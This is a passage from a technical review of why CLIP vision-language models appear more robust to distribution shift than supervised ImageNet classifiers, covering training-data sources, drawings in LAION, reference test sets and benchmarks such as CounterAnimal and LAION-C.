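To test the effect of text, they needed images with both class labels and ordinary captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. For 94% of these, the text contained the class name. They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the same images and their class labels.

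The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trends on the shifted test sets, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Replacing each caption with a template containing the class name raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's 48.7%, but also did not improve effective robustness.

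Because the images were identical, this is good evidence that captions alone do not move a model off the supervised trend. However, the models were weak, with the CLIP model getting only 9.1% on ObjectNet even with full captions. Captions might matter more with hundreds of millions of images.

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms as prompts for an already trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect.

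An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a supervised model scores 70% on ImageNet and 57.5% on ImageNet-V2, and lies on a trend with a slope of 1 on the probit scale. Replacing half its predictions with random guesses among 1,000 classes roughly halves both scores, to 35% and 28.8%. The trend predicts only 23.6% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 35% on ImageNet, so the degraded model appears to have gained five points of effective robustness. Tu and colleagues later got a compatible result with prompts written by language models. These prompts often raised CLIP's accuracy, but the models stayed on their original lines for individual visual factors.

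The contrastive loss made little difference either. Fang and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet images with contrastive and related methods that use no text, such as SimCLRv2 and SwAV, and found that they had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the source of the images. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, lie above the supervised trend. Fang and colleagues tried to reach the same position with almost no language. They started with a network trained on the YFCC images without their captions, using SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the about 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class. Finally, they trained the network further on these images as an ordinary classifier.

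| Model trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier was a little less accurate than CLIP on both measures and had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training images almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness, and that text helps only indirectly, by allowing training on varied, unlabelled images.

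The conclusion fits all five lines of evidence, but the YFCC result is less clear-cut than the ImageNet one. Captions still determined which images received labels, so language had some influence on the classifier. The experiments also do not show which property of the images matters.

### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six data sources. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each source: Flickr (YFCC), LAION, Conceptual Captions (web images with their alternative text), Reddit, Shutterstock (stock photos), and Wikipedia. They then compared the trends between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on four shifted test sets.

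On ImageNet-V2, the models followed the same trend whichever of the six data sources they were trained on. On the other test sets, the trends differed, and no source was best everywhere. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the other three sources on ImageNet-R. Models trained on carefully curated Wikipedia data did not consistently beat those trained on data with minimal filtering.

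Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the lines of models trained on 15 million pairs from either one, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture. As Nguyen and colleagues changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's trend to the other's. Averaging the outputs of a Flickr-trained and a LAION-trained model also gave points on the mixture's line, so one can estimate where a mixture will fall without training on it.

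They explain this with a simplified two-class case, much like the one Miller and colleagues used. Each dataset has a direction that separates its two classes, θ for the training set and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two test sets. It also has a number ρ that measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise. For a large training set, accuracy on the first test set is approximately

acc₁ = Φ( cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ρα/ξ )

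where Φ turns a probit value back into an accuracy, α grows with the number of training examples, and ξ measures the randomness of the training method. The formula for the second test set is the same with θ₂ and ρ₂. Dividing one probit accuracy by the other cancels ρ, α and ξ, and leaves the slope of the trend:

slope = cos(θ₂, θ)ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ)ρ₁)

More data or a better training method therefore moves a model along the line, while only a change in the direction of the training data can change the line's slope.

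Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy and their directions are at right angles. Source A lies 30° from the first test set and 60° from the second, which gives a slope of 0.58. Source B lies 45° from both, which gives a slope of 1. If A and B are equally strong, an equal mixture lies 37.5° from the first test set, which gives a slope of 0.77. A model with 70% accuracy on the first test set would then score 62% on the second if it had trained on A, 70% if on B, and 66% if on the mixture.

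The same mathematics may help explain LAION. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in this simplified case, filtering a collection with a model more robust than one trained on the unfiltered collection produces a model whose slope lies between theirs. LAION was filtered with an OpenAI CLIP model, so models trained on LAION may owe part of their position to OpenAI's data, and the two groups may not be fully independent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nobody had yet shown that OpenAI's model has a steeper slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl.

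Their training sets were also much smaller than OpenAI's 400 million pairs. They argue that the results should hold at larger scale because the number of images does not change the trend, and they cite a note by OpenCLIP's developers that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share a trend with OpenAI's. That conflicts somewhat with their own finding that the trend differs between data sources, so it can hold only roughly, or only on some test sets.

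### Training CLIP without drawings

Nguyen and colleagues compared whole sources, each containing many kinds of picture. The simplest explanation for CLIP's advantage on drawings is that its training data contain drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing the drawings from that data.

They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-identical images. One annotator sorted 19,000 of the images into natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) and ambiguous cases. The team trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted as natural or as renditions were classified correctly on a validation sample. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. At the strict setting,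 renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M but only 0.4% of the ImageNet training set.

They then trained CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 design, a smaller vision transformer that splits images into 32-pixel squares, on four datasets of equal size. One contained only natural images, two had 13 million and 16 million of the natural images replaced with renditions, and the fourth was a random sample of LAION-200M.

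| Training set (57 million pairs) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets | Rendition test sets, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

The natural column averages ImageNet validation, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. The rendition columns average ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet sets of drawings, paintings and graphics. The cleaning removed test images of the wrong kind. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for instance, the annotator found 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones.

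Training without renditions cut accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets by more than half compared with training on the random sample. On the natural sets, before cleaning, it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Accuracy on natural photographs alone would not have distinguished these models, although one was almost twice as accurate as another on drawings.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch separately, the models trained only on natural images lay much closer to supervised ResNets than the models trained on renditions. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, all the CLIP models had similar effective robustness. Drawings in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on drawings, but not its advantage on ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. Models trained on Reddit data did well on ObjectNet in the six-source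 comparison, which suggests that the type of photograph matters there, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Copies of the test images are not the main reason for the drop. Cherti and colleagues had found that 3.8% of ImageNet-R images and 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch images had likely duplicates in LAION-400M, but removing these from the test sets changed the accuracy of their best model by about 0.1 points or less. Some of Mayilvahanan's team had earlier removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But when the team ran the new classifiers on that reduced training set, they found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. CLIP seems to need other images in the same style as the test images.

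The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the strict classifiers discarded most of LAION-200M as ambiguous, so the natural-only set differs from the random sample in more than its lack of drawings. The two mixed datasets largely address this concern, because they also exclude the ambiguous images yet match the random sample on renditions. Second, the team did not control which objects appear in each set, so natural images and renditions may show different things. The relative loss was stable for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so it is plausible, but not certain, that it would persist at 400 million or 2 billion.

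### Differences within one source

The models that Cherti and colleagues trained on LAION-2B rank in the same order on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets. The letter in each model's name gives its size, from B (base) through L (large) and H (huge) to g (giant).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5% | 58.2% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 48.8% | 25.4% |
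| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 62.3% | 56.1% | 80.6% | 56.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 63.3% | 87.4% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 76.7% | 69.6% | 65.2% | 88.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 59.2% |

Kendall's tau between ImageNet and each of the other columns is 1, so choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have given the best of these models on every shifted set. This is an easy test, however, because the models span more than 11 points on ImageNet and most of the gains come with larger models.

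The ImageNet ranking of two models can reverse on shifted test sets when one has a larger network and the other has more training data. ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million LAION pairs scores 64.8% on ImageNet, below the 66.5% of ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. But ViT-L/14 averages 54.2% on the five shifted sets, and ViT-B/32 averages 52.5%. Both were trained for 34 billion examples, counting repeats, on data from the same source, so neither the source nor the length of training explains the reversal.

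ImageNet-A is probably part of the reason. Among models trained on LAION-2B, going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 adds less than 4 points on ImageNet but almost 13 on ImageNet-A, so smaller image patches may help more on ImageNet-A than ImageNet accuracy suggests. Models trained on LAION therefore follow the same trend only approximately.

Network design matters more for some artificial shifts. Tu and colleagues tested LAION-trained models on ImageNet photographs altered by a program to imitate three-dimensional effects, such as fog that thickens with distance or blur from a moving camera. Although the models shared a data source, they followed two trends. The trend was steeper for models with convolutional image encoders than for those with vision transformers, so the same rise in ImageNet accuracy brought a larger gain on the altered pictures. The difference in slope grew as the effects became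 stronger.

The way training images are cropped may also affect whether a model follows the trend. Tu and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicts how well CLIP models find images from captions and captions from images, with OpenAI's models slightly off the LAION trend. Four LAION-trained models with convolutional (ConvNeXt) image encoders fell far below that trend. These four were trained only on crops covering at least 90% of each picture, whereas the usual method also includes small crops. Tu and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety hurt search, but they did not retrain the models to check.

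Fang and colleagues' conclusion that data matter most therefore holds better for some tests than for others. They studied classification under natural shifts, and the clearest exceptions involve artificial changes and image search.

### BLIP, other training methods and private data

Tu and colleagues also compared CLIP with BLIP, BLIP-2, SigLIP and ViTamin, a newer vision-language model with its own image encoder design. The first column of figures below appears to be average accuracy over ImageNet validation and several shifted sets, because OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 59% in it and 68% on ImageNet alone. The second column is accuracy on the photographs with three-dimensional effects.

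| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy with 3D effects |
|---|---|---|
| ViTamin-L | 79% | 53% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75% | 46% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72% | 46% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 68% | 38% |
| ViTamin-Base | 62% | 35% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59% | 34% |
| BLIP-2 | 53% | 37% |
| BLIP-Base | 51% | 27% |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 25 are in the same order in both columns, two are in opposite orders and one is tied, so Kendall's tau is 0.82. Both reversed pairs involve BLIP-2, which is less accurate on average than ViTamin-Base and CLIP ViT-B/16 but more accurate on the altered pictures.

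This limited direct evidence on the BLIP family suggests that BLIP-2 does not quite follow the others, but one version of each is too few to establish a separate trend. Tu and colleagues also report that the training method affects robustness to individual visual factors. However, these models also differ in their data, so the comparison cannot show whether the method or the data is responsible.

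The same limit applies to every model whose developers keep their training data private. SigLIP learned from WebLI, a private Google collection, and nobody outside Google can retrain it on different images to see whether its trend moves. Experiments on Flickr, LAION and other public collections show directly that changing the images moves the trend, at least for models trained on up to 57 million pairs. The evidence that training data affects the trend of OpenAI's CLIP is indirect but fairly strong, because Cherti and colleagues matched its design and most of its training and still found different behaviour. SigLIP differs in too many ways at once to support even an indirect case.

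Developers now also put more effort into selecting their training data, which creates more sources with different strengths. MetaCLIP-400M is a set of image-text pairs from the web that its makers balanced by topic. Tu and colleagues compared a ViT-L/14 trained on it with one trained on LAION-2B. Average accuracy over ImageNet validation and the shifted sets was 76% for the MetaCLIP model and 72% for the LAION model. On ImageNet-X images of objects that look larger than usual, the MetaCLIP model scored 74% and the LAION model 82%.

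Another ViT-L/14, trained on an unfiltered web collection called CommonPool, had the same 72% average as the LAION-2B model but scored 10 points lower on the images of larger objects. In image and caption search, its top five results included the right match 80% of the time, compared with 87% for the LAION-2B model.

These comparisons only cover models up to about 2024, before SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. Some newer models with nearly equal ImageNet scores probably still differ on sketches, unusual viewpoints or image search, particularly when their training images come from different sources.

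## Does the answer change with the test set that is called in-distribution?

Yes, it can even reverse, because effective robustness depends on which test set supplies the in-distribution accuracy. CLIP models look more robust than supervised classifiers when that test set is ImageNet, but less robust when it is drawn from the kind of data CLIP trains on. When researchers use both test sets together, most of the difference disappears. Researchers disagree about whether this makes CLIP's robustness an illusion, and test sets built to be hard for web-trained models have not settled the question.

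### Swapping the reference

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images. They used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. When they plotted accuracy on it against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line lay above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on YFCC makes a model more robust. When they instead plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

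The models and their ImageNet-V2 scores were the same in both plots. A model usually does best on new images from the source it trained on, so the ImageNet-V2 score predicted from ImageNet accuracy is high for models trained on ImageNet and low for models trained on Flickr images. Predicting from accuracy on YFCC, which consists of Flickr images, reverses this. Each group therefore looks robust when the reference test set comes from the other group's data.

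The same reversal occurs between ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet when both are tested on CIFAR-10.2, so language does not explain the effect. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the ImageNet classifiers lay above the CIFAR-10 trend. Shi and colleagues found that they lie below it when the reference accuracy is measured on ImageNet images sorted into the CIFAR-10 classes.

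YFCC and LAION images have captions but no class labels, so the team had to make labelled test sets from them. Their program worked much like Fang and colleagues' caption search, but looked for class names in the Flickr tags of each YFCC image and in the whole caption of each LAION image, since LAION has no tags. The team kept the classes with at least 100 labelled images and moved 50 images per class from the training data to the test set. This produced 22,550 YFCC test images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION test images in 408 classes. All comparisons use only the classes found in every test set.

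Nobody checked these labels by hand. A photograph tagged "jaguar" may show a car, and the program would still count it as the animal. The method also favours common objects and images whose text names the object plainly, which are probably the easiest for a CLIP model to learn from. These test sets are closer to the training data than ImageNet is, but they are not a random sample of it.

### From two lines to one plane

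Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies at once. On the logit scale, the models lay close to a flat plane in three dimensions, so they fitted

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

where x is accuracy on the first in-distribution test set, y is accuracy on the second, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The fit chooses the two weights and the constant b. Effective robustness is then a model's actual accuracy on the shifted set minus β(x, y).

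An invented example shows how one plane can produce two separate trends. Let X, Y and Z be the logits of accuracy on ImageNet, on a LAION test set and on a shifted set. Suppose every model follows the plane

Z = 0.5X + 0.5Y

Supervised classifiers do worse on the LAION images than on ImageNet (Y = X − 1.3), while CLIP models do better (Y = X + 0.4). Substituting these into the plane gives Z = X − 0.65 for the supervised classifiers and Z = X + 0.2 for CLIP. When Z is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, CLIP's line is therefore 0.85 above the supervised line.

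In terms of Y, the same relations are Z = Y + 0.65 for the supervised classifiers and Z = Y − 0.2 for the CLIP models, so the supervised line is 0.85 higher on a plot against LAION accuracy.

For example, a supervised classifier might score 75% on ImageNet and 45.0% on LAION, while a CLIP model scores 60% and 69.1%. The plane predicts that they will score 61.0% and 64.7% on the shifted set. If the CLIP model scores 66% there, its effective robustness is 1.3 points relative to the plane, but 22.1 points relative to the supervised line, which predicts 43.9%. Using both references changes the explanation for the CLIP model's lead, but it is still the better choice for the shifted images despite scoring 15 points lower on ImageNet.

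### How much the plane explains

Shi and colleagues trained or collected 107 models to compare ImageNet with LAION. Of these, 37 were trained on ImageNet alone, 14 were CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 were trained on a mixture of the two. In the table below, the line uses ImageNet accuracy alone and the plane uses both ImageNet and LAION accuracy. Both were fitted to all 107 models. The last two columns are for OpenCLIP models that the team downloaded and left out of the fits.

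| Shifted test set | R², line | R², plane | LAION models' effective robustness, line | Same, plane | OpenCLIP's effective robustness, line | Same, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
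| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The line's low R² values on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch match the weak pooled correlations that other studies found. Adding LAION accuracy raises the R² values to 0.982 and 0.937 and reduces the LAION models' average effective robustness from 5.96 points to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of training data.

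The zero is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the LAION models helped determine the plane. A plane can pass through any three points, and there are three groups of models here, so some plane would bring all three group averages close to zero almost regardless of how robust the models were.

The rise in R² is better evidence. An extra predictor never lowers R² on the models used for the fit, but a random one would add less than 0.01 here. LAION accuracy clearly helps predict shifted accuracy, but it may do so mostly by identifying which models trained on LAION, since a yes-or-no label for that would also separate two parallel lines. The models trained on mixtures are a useful check because they have intermediate accuracies. When Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit, the average error in predicting their accuracy rose from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R and from 1.47 to 2.91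 points on ObjectNet. The plane therefore predicts the accuracy of models trained on new mixtures quite well, though less well on ObjectNet.

The downloaded OpenCLIP models are a harder test of the plane because they are vision transformers (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M, whereas the CLIP models in the fit have ResNet image encoders and far less training data. The plane still accounts for most of CLIP's apparent advantage, as the downloaded models' average effective robustness falls from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, however, 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remain. The average of 1.3 is also small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the average absolute error is 2.6 points. The downloaded models have nearly identical scores, so this is close to a test of a single model.

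Models trained on YFCC gave similar results. The effective robustness of downloaded OpenCLIP models fell from 6.0 points to 1.3. For SLIP, which adds SimCLR training to CLIP's, it fell from 10.6 points to 3.2 but was still 5.8 points on ImageNet-R and 5.0 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues left this case open, because SimCLR's altered images may in effect change the training data.

The method also needs a test set from each model's training data, which rules out models with private data, such as OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP. The LAION test set could replace OpenAI's data, but CLIP models trained on the two sources follow different trends, so the original problem would return in a milder form. Shi and colleagues also assume that the in-distribution sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, which is plausible for Flickr and ImageNet photographs but would fail for more specialised data.

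The choice of reference can change which of two models trained on the same data looks more robust. Shi and colleagues ranked their LAION models by effective robustness twice, once against LAION accuracy alone and once against ImageNet and LAION accuracy together. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65 on ImageNet-R but −0.49 on ImageNet-V2, where the models differ so little that their order is probably mostly noise.

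### Photographs chosen to fool CLIP

Researchers designed most shifted versions of ImageNet, especially ImageNet-A, to be hard for models trained on ImageNet. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set designed to be hard for CLIP. It targets cases where a model relies on the background to recognise an animal.

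They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed poor images by hand and labelled the background of the rest as snow, grass, water and so on. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

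All the other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard photographs. The supervised classifiers did too, but their accuracy usually fell by less. The team then repeated the procedure, using a supervised ResNet-50 to choose the easy and hard backgrounds, and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Model | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | CounterAnimal-I, easy | CounterAnimal-I, hard |
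|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 80.7% | 53.0% |
| Supervised ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% | 82.4% | 59.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 85.1% | 66.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 57.3% | 37.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 78.9% | 63.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 81.7% | 67.6% |

Comparing only the size of the drop makes CLIP look worse than it is, because many CLIP models are less accurate on the easy photographs to begin with. It is fairer to compare models that do equally well on those. The supervised ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 are equally accurate on CounterAnimal's easy photographs, but the supervised model is 4.7 points ahead on the hard ones. In a similar comparison, the supervised ResNet-101 is 1.9 points ahead of the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. These gaps are small next to CLIP's lead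 on sketches and cartoons.

On CounterAnimal-I the order reverses. ResNet-101 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 score about the same on the easy photographs, but CLIP is 8.1 points ahead on the hard ones. Supervised classifiers and CLIP models therefore each do better on photographs selected to fool the other, so neither set can show which kind of model is more robust in general.

Part of each model's drop also comes from the selection itself, because picking the worst backgrounds for a particular model includes some on which it did badly by chance. The CLIP model used to make the split lost 30.2 points on CounterAnimal, more than any other CLIP model in the study. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates, its loss shrank to 23.5 points, and they concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the prompt. The drops of the other CLIP models are better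 evidence because those models were not used in the selection.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds are rare in web data. For each animal, they counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches from LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed, and the hard background was more common for seven. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. This broadly supports their explanation that CLIP learned to associate an animal with its usual setting.

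Their theoretical analysis reaches a similar conclusion. In a simplified case with one feature for the animal and one for the background, they prove that contrastive training makes a model rely on the background if the background is prominent and nearly always appears with the same animal. They tested this by fine-tuning CLIP models on objects in nine classes, with 80% of each class on its own background colour. CLIP's contrastive loss did no more to prevent reliance on the background than ordinary classifier training did. That fits the earlier result that the loss contributes little to CLIP's robustness.

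Later work disputes the role of backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on the CounterAnimal photographs with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at around 10 points for one strong model and 6 for another, with or without the method, so background alone cannot explain it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the errors to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. A polar bear photographed on grass may also be further away or at a different angle. If so, CLIP still does worse on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, but the drop does not measure only its reliance on backgrounds.

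*From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 cases in which parts of a CLIP model contributed to confident ImageNet predictions for the wrong reasons. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, but significantly worse at handling ambiguous class names and text inside the image. Both problems arise because CLIP matches images to words, which an ordinary supervised classifier doesn't do.

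### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C is an older test set that adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs. These were new to a model trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that web-trained models may do well on ImageNet-C simply because they saw the same distortions in training. (This Li is not the lead author of BLIP.)

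They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches from other images. The others shift strips of the image sideways, redraw it in bent vertical lines, scatter geometric shapes over it, or alter its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, which gives 131,040 test images.

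In the feature space of a CLIP model, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which suggests that LAION-C's images are the more unusual of the two. Models' scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. Across 40 models, Kendall's tau between the rankings on the two test sets was 0.66, so the rankings often differed.

The results say little about zero-shot classifiers, however, because the CLIP models in the main comparison had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

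| Model | Training before final tuning on ImageNet | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | CLIP, LAION-2B | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images, ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | None | 82.3% | 33.2% |
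| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 19.9% |

The best CLIP-pretrained models are well ahead of the supervised ones, but they are also larger and more accurate on ImageNet. Only one pair can be compared at the same ImageNet accuracy. In that pair, the supervised ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled images, beats the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/32 by 10.7 points. The difference may come from the ViT-B/32's coarser image patches, so this pair cannot show that supervised training is better. But it doesn't show the consistent advantage that CLIP models have on sketches.

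Among the five CLIP-pretrained models, the ranking by ImageNet accuracy mostly matches the ranking on LAION-C. Seven of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both, two are reversed and one is tied on ImageNet, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.5. Both reversed pairs include OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which came first on LAION-C but was 0.3 points behind the two largest models on ImageNet.

The closest thing to a zero-shot test on LAION-C used two general chatbots from 2024. Given the names of the 16 categories, GPT-4o classified 54.1% of a sample correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person in a laboratory experiment. So models that match images to names can cope with unfamiliar distortions, but these two chatbots are very different from CLIP.

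### Is CLIP's robustness real?

The evidence could mean that CLIP generalises better, having learned to recognise objects in kinds of image it has never seen. Alternatively, it could mean that ImageNet accuracy understates what CLIP has learned from its training data, and that CLIP succeeds on sketches and cartoons only because it had already seen many of them.

The best evidence for better generalisation came from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* For each test image, they removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any image in ImageNet's training set did. A CLIP model trained on the rest was only slightly less accurate on the shifted sets. In their 2024 follow-up, the experiment on training without drawings, they found that many drawings had survived this filter, which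 weakened the result.

In that follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found some evidence of generalisation. A model trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings, so it must have learned something from photographs that transfers. The models trained only on photographs also kept their advantage over supervised classifiers on unusual photographs. This could mean that they generalise better, or just that the web contains more unusual photographs than ImageNet does.

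There is also broader evidence that ImageNet understates CLIP. The 2023 study found that 2.67% of ImageNet validation images have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set, but only 0.14% have them in LAION-400M. For ImageNet-Sketch, the figures were 0.04% in ImageNet's training set and 3.1% in LAION-400M. The duplicates themselves matter little, but they indicate which training data each test set resembles. CLIP's accuracy also rose with resemblance to its training images, from 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION to as much as 69% on those with a duplicate.

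CLIP also does best on objects it has seen often. Udandarao et al. (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that its accuracy on a concept rises by the same amount each time the number of training examples is multiplied by a fixed factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds ten points, going to 100,000 adds another ten. A model that generalised easily to unfamiliar objects would depend less on the number of examples.

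The plane is also consistent with this second reading, but does not prove it. Since LAION includes many drawings, the LAION test set probably contains some as well. A high score on it may partly reflect skill with drawings, and adjusting for that score would then remove part of CLIP's advantage on shifted images. Shi and colleagues' result shows that this advantage is mostly predictable from CLIP's accuracy on images like its training data, not that it is absent.

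The second reading, that CLIP mostly benefits from having seen similar pictures, explains more of the evidence, especially for drawings. The main reasons not to dismiss the first, that CLIP generalises better, are the remaining 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and the advantage on unusual photographs. CLIP is the better choice for sorting sketches under either reading, because it is more accurate on them. The readings differ for images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a specialised medical instrument. CLIP's lead over supervised classifiers should carry over to those images if the first reading is right, but if the second is right, its results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are a poor guide to its accuracy there.

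## What does ImageNet accuracy measure in a model not trained on ImageNet?

ImageNet accuracy measures how often a model, given a particular set of class names and prompts, reproduces ImageNet's labels, many of which are wrong or incomplete. Changing the names or prompts can shift accuracy by several points and reverse the ranking of two good models. Correcting the labels raises the accuracy of vision-language models more than that of supervised classifiers, but this accounts for only a small part of CLIP's lead on images from shifted distributions. Developers have also used ImageNet to choose prompts and training data, which probably raises their models' accuracy on ImageNet more than on other images.

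### Class names and prompts

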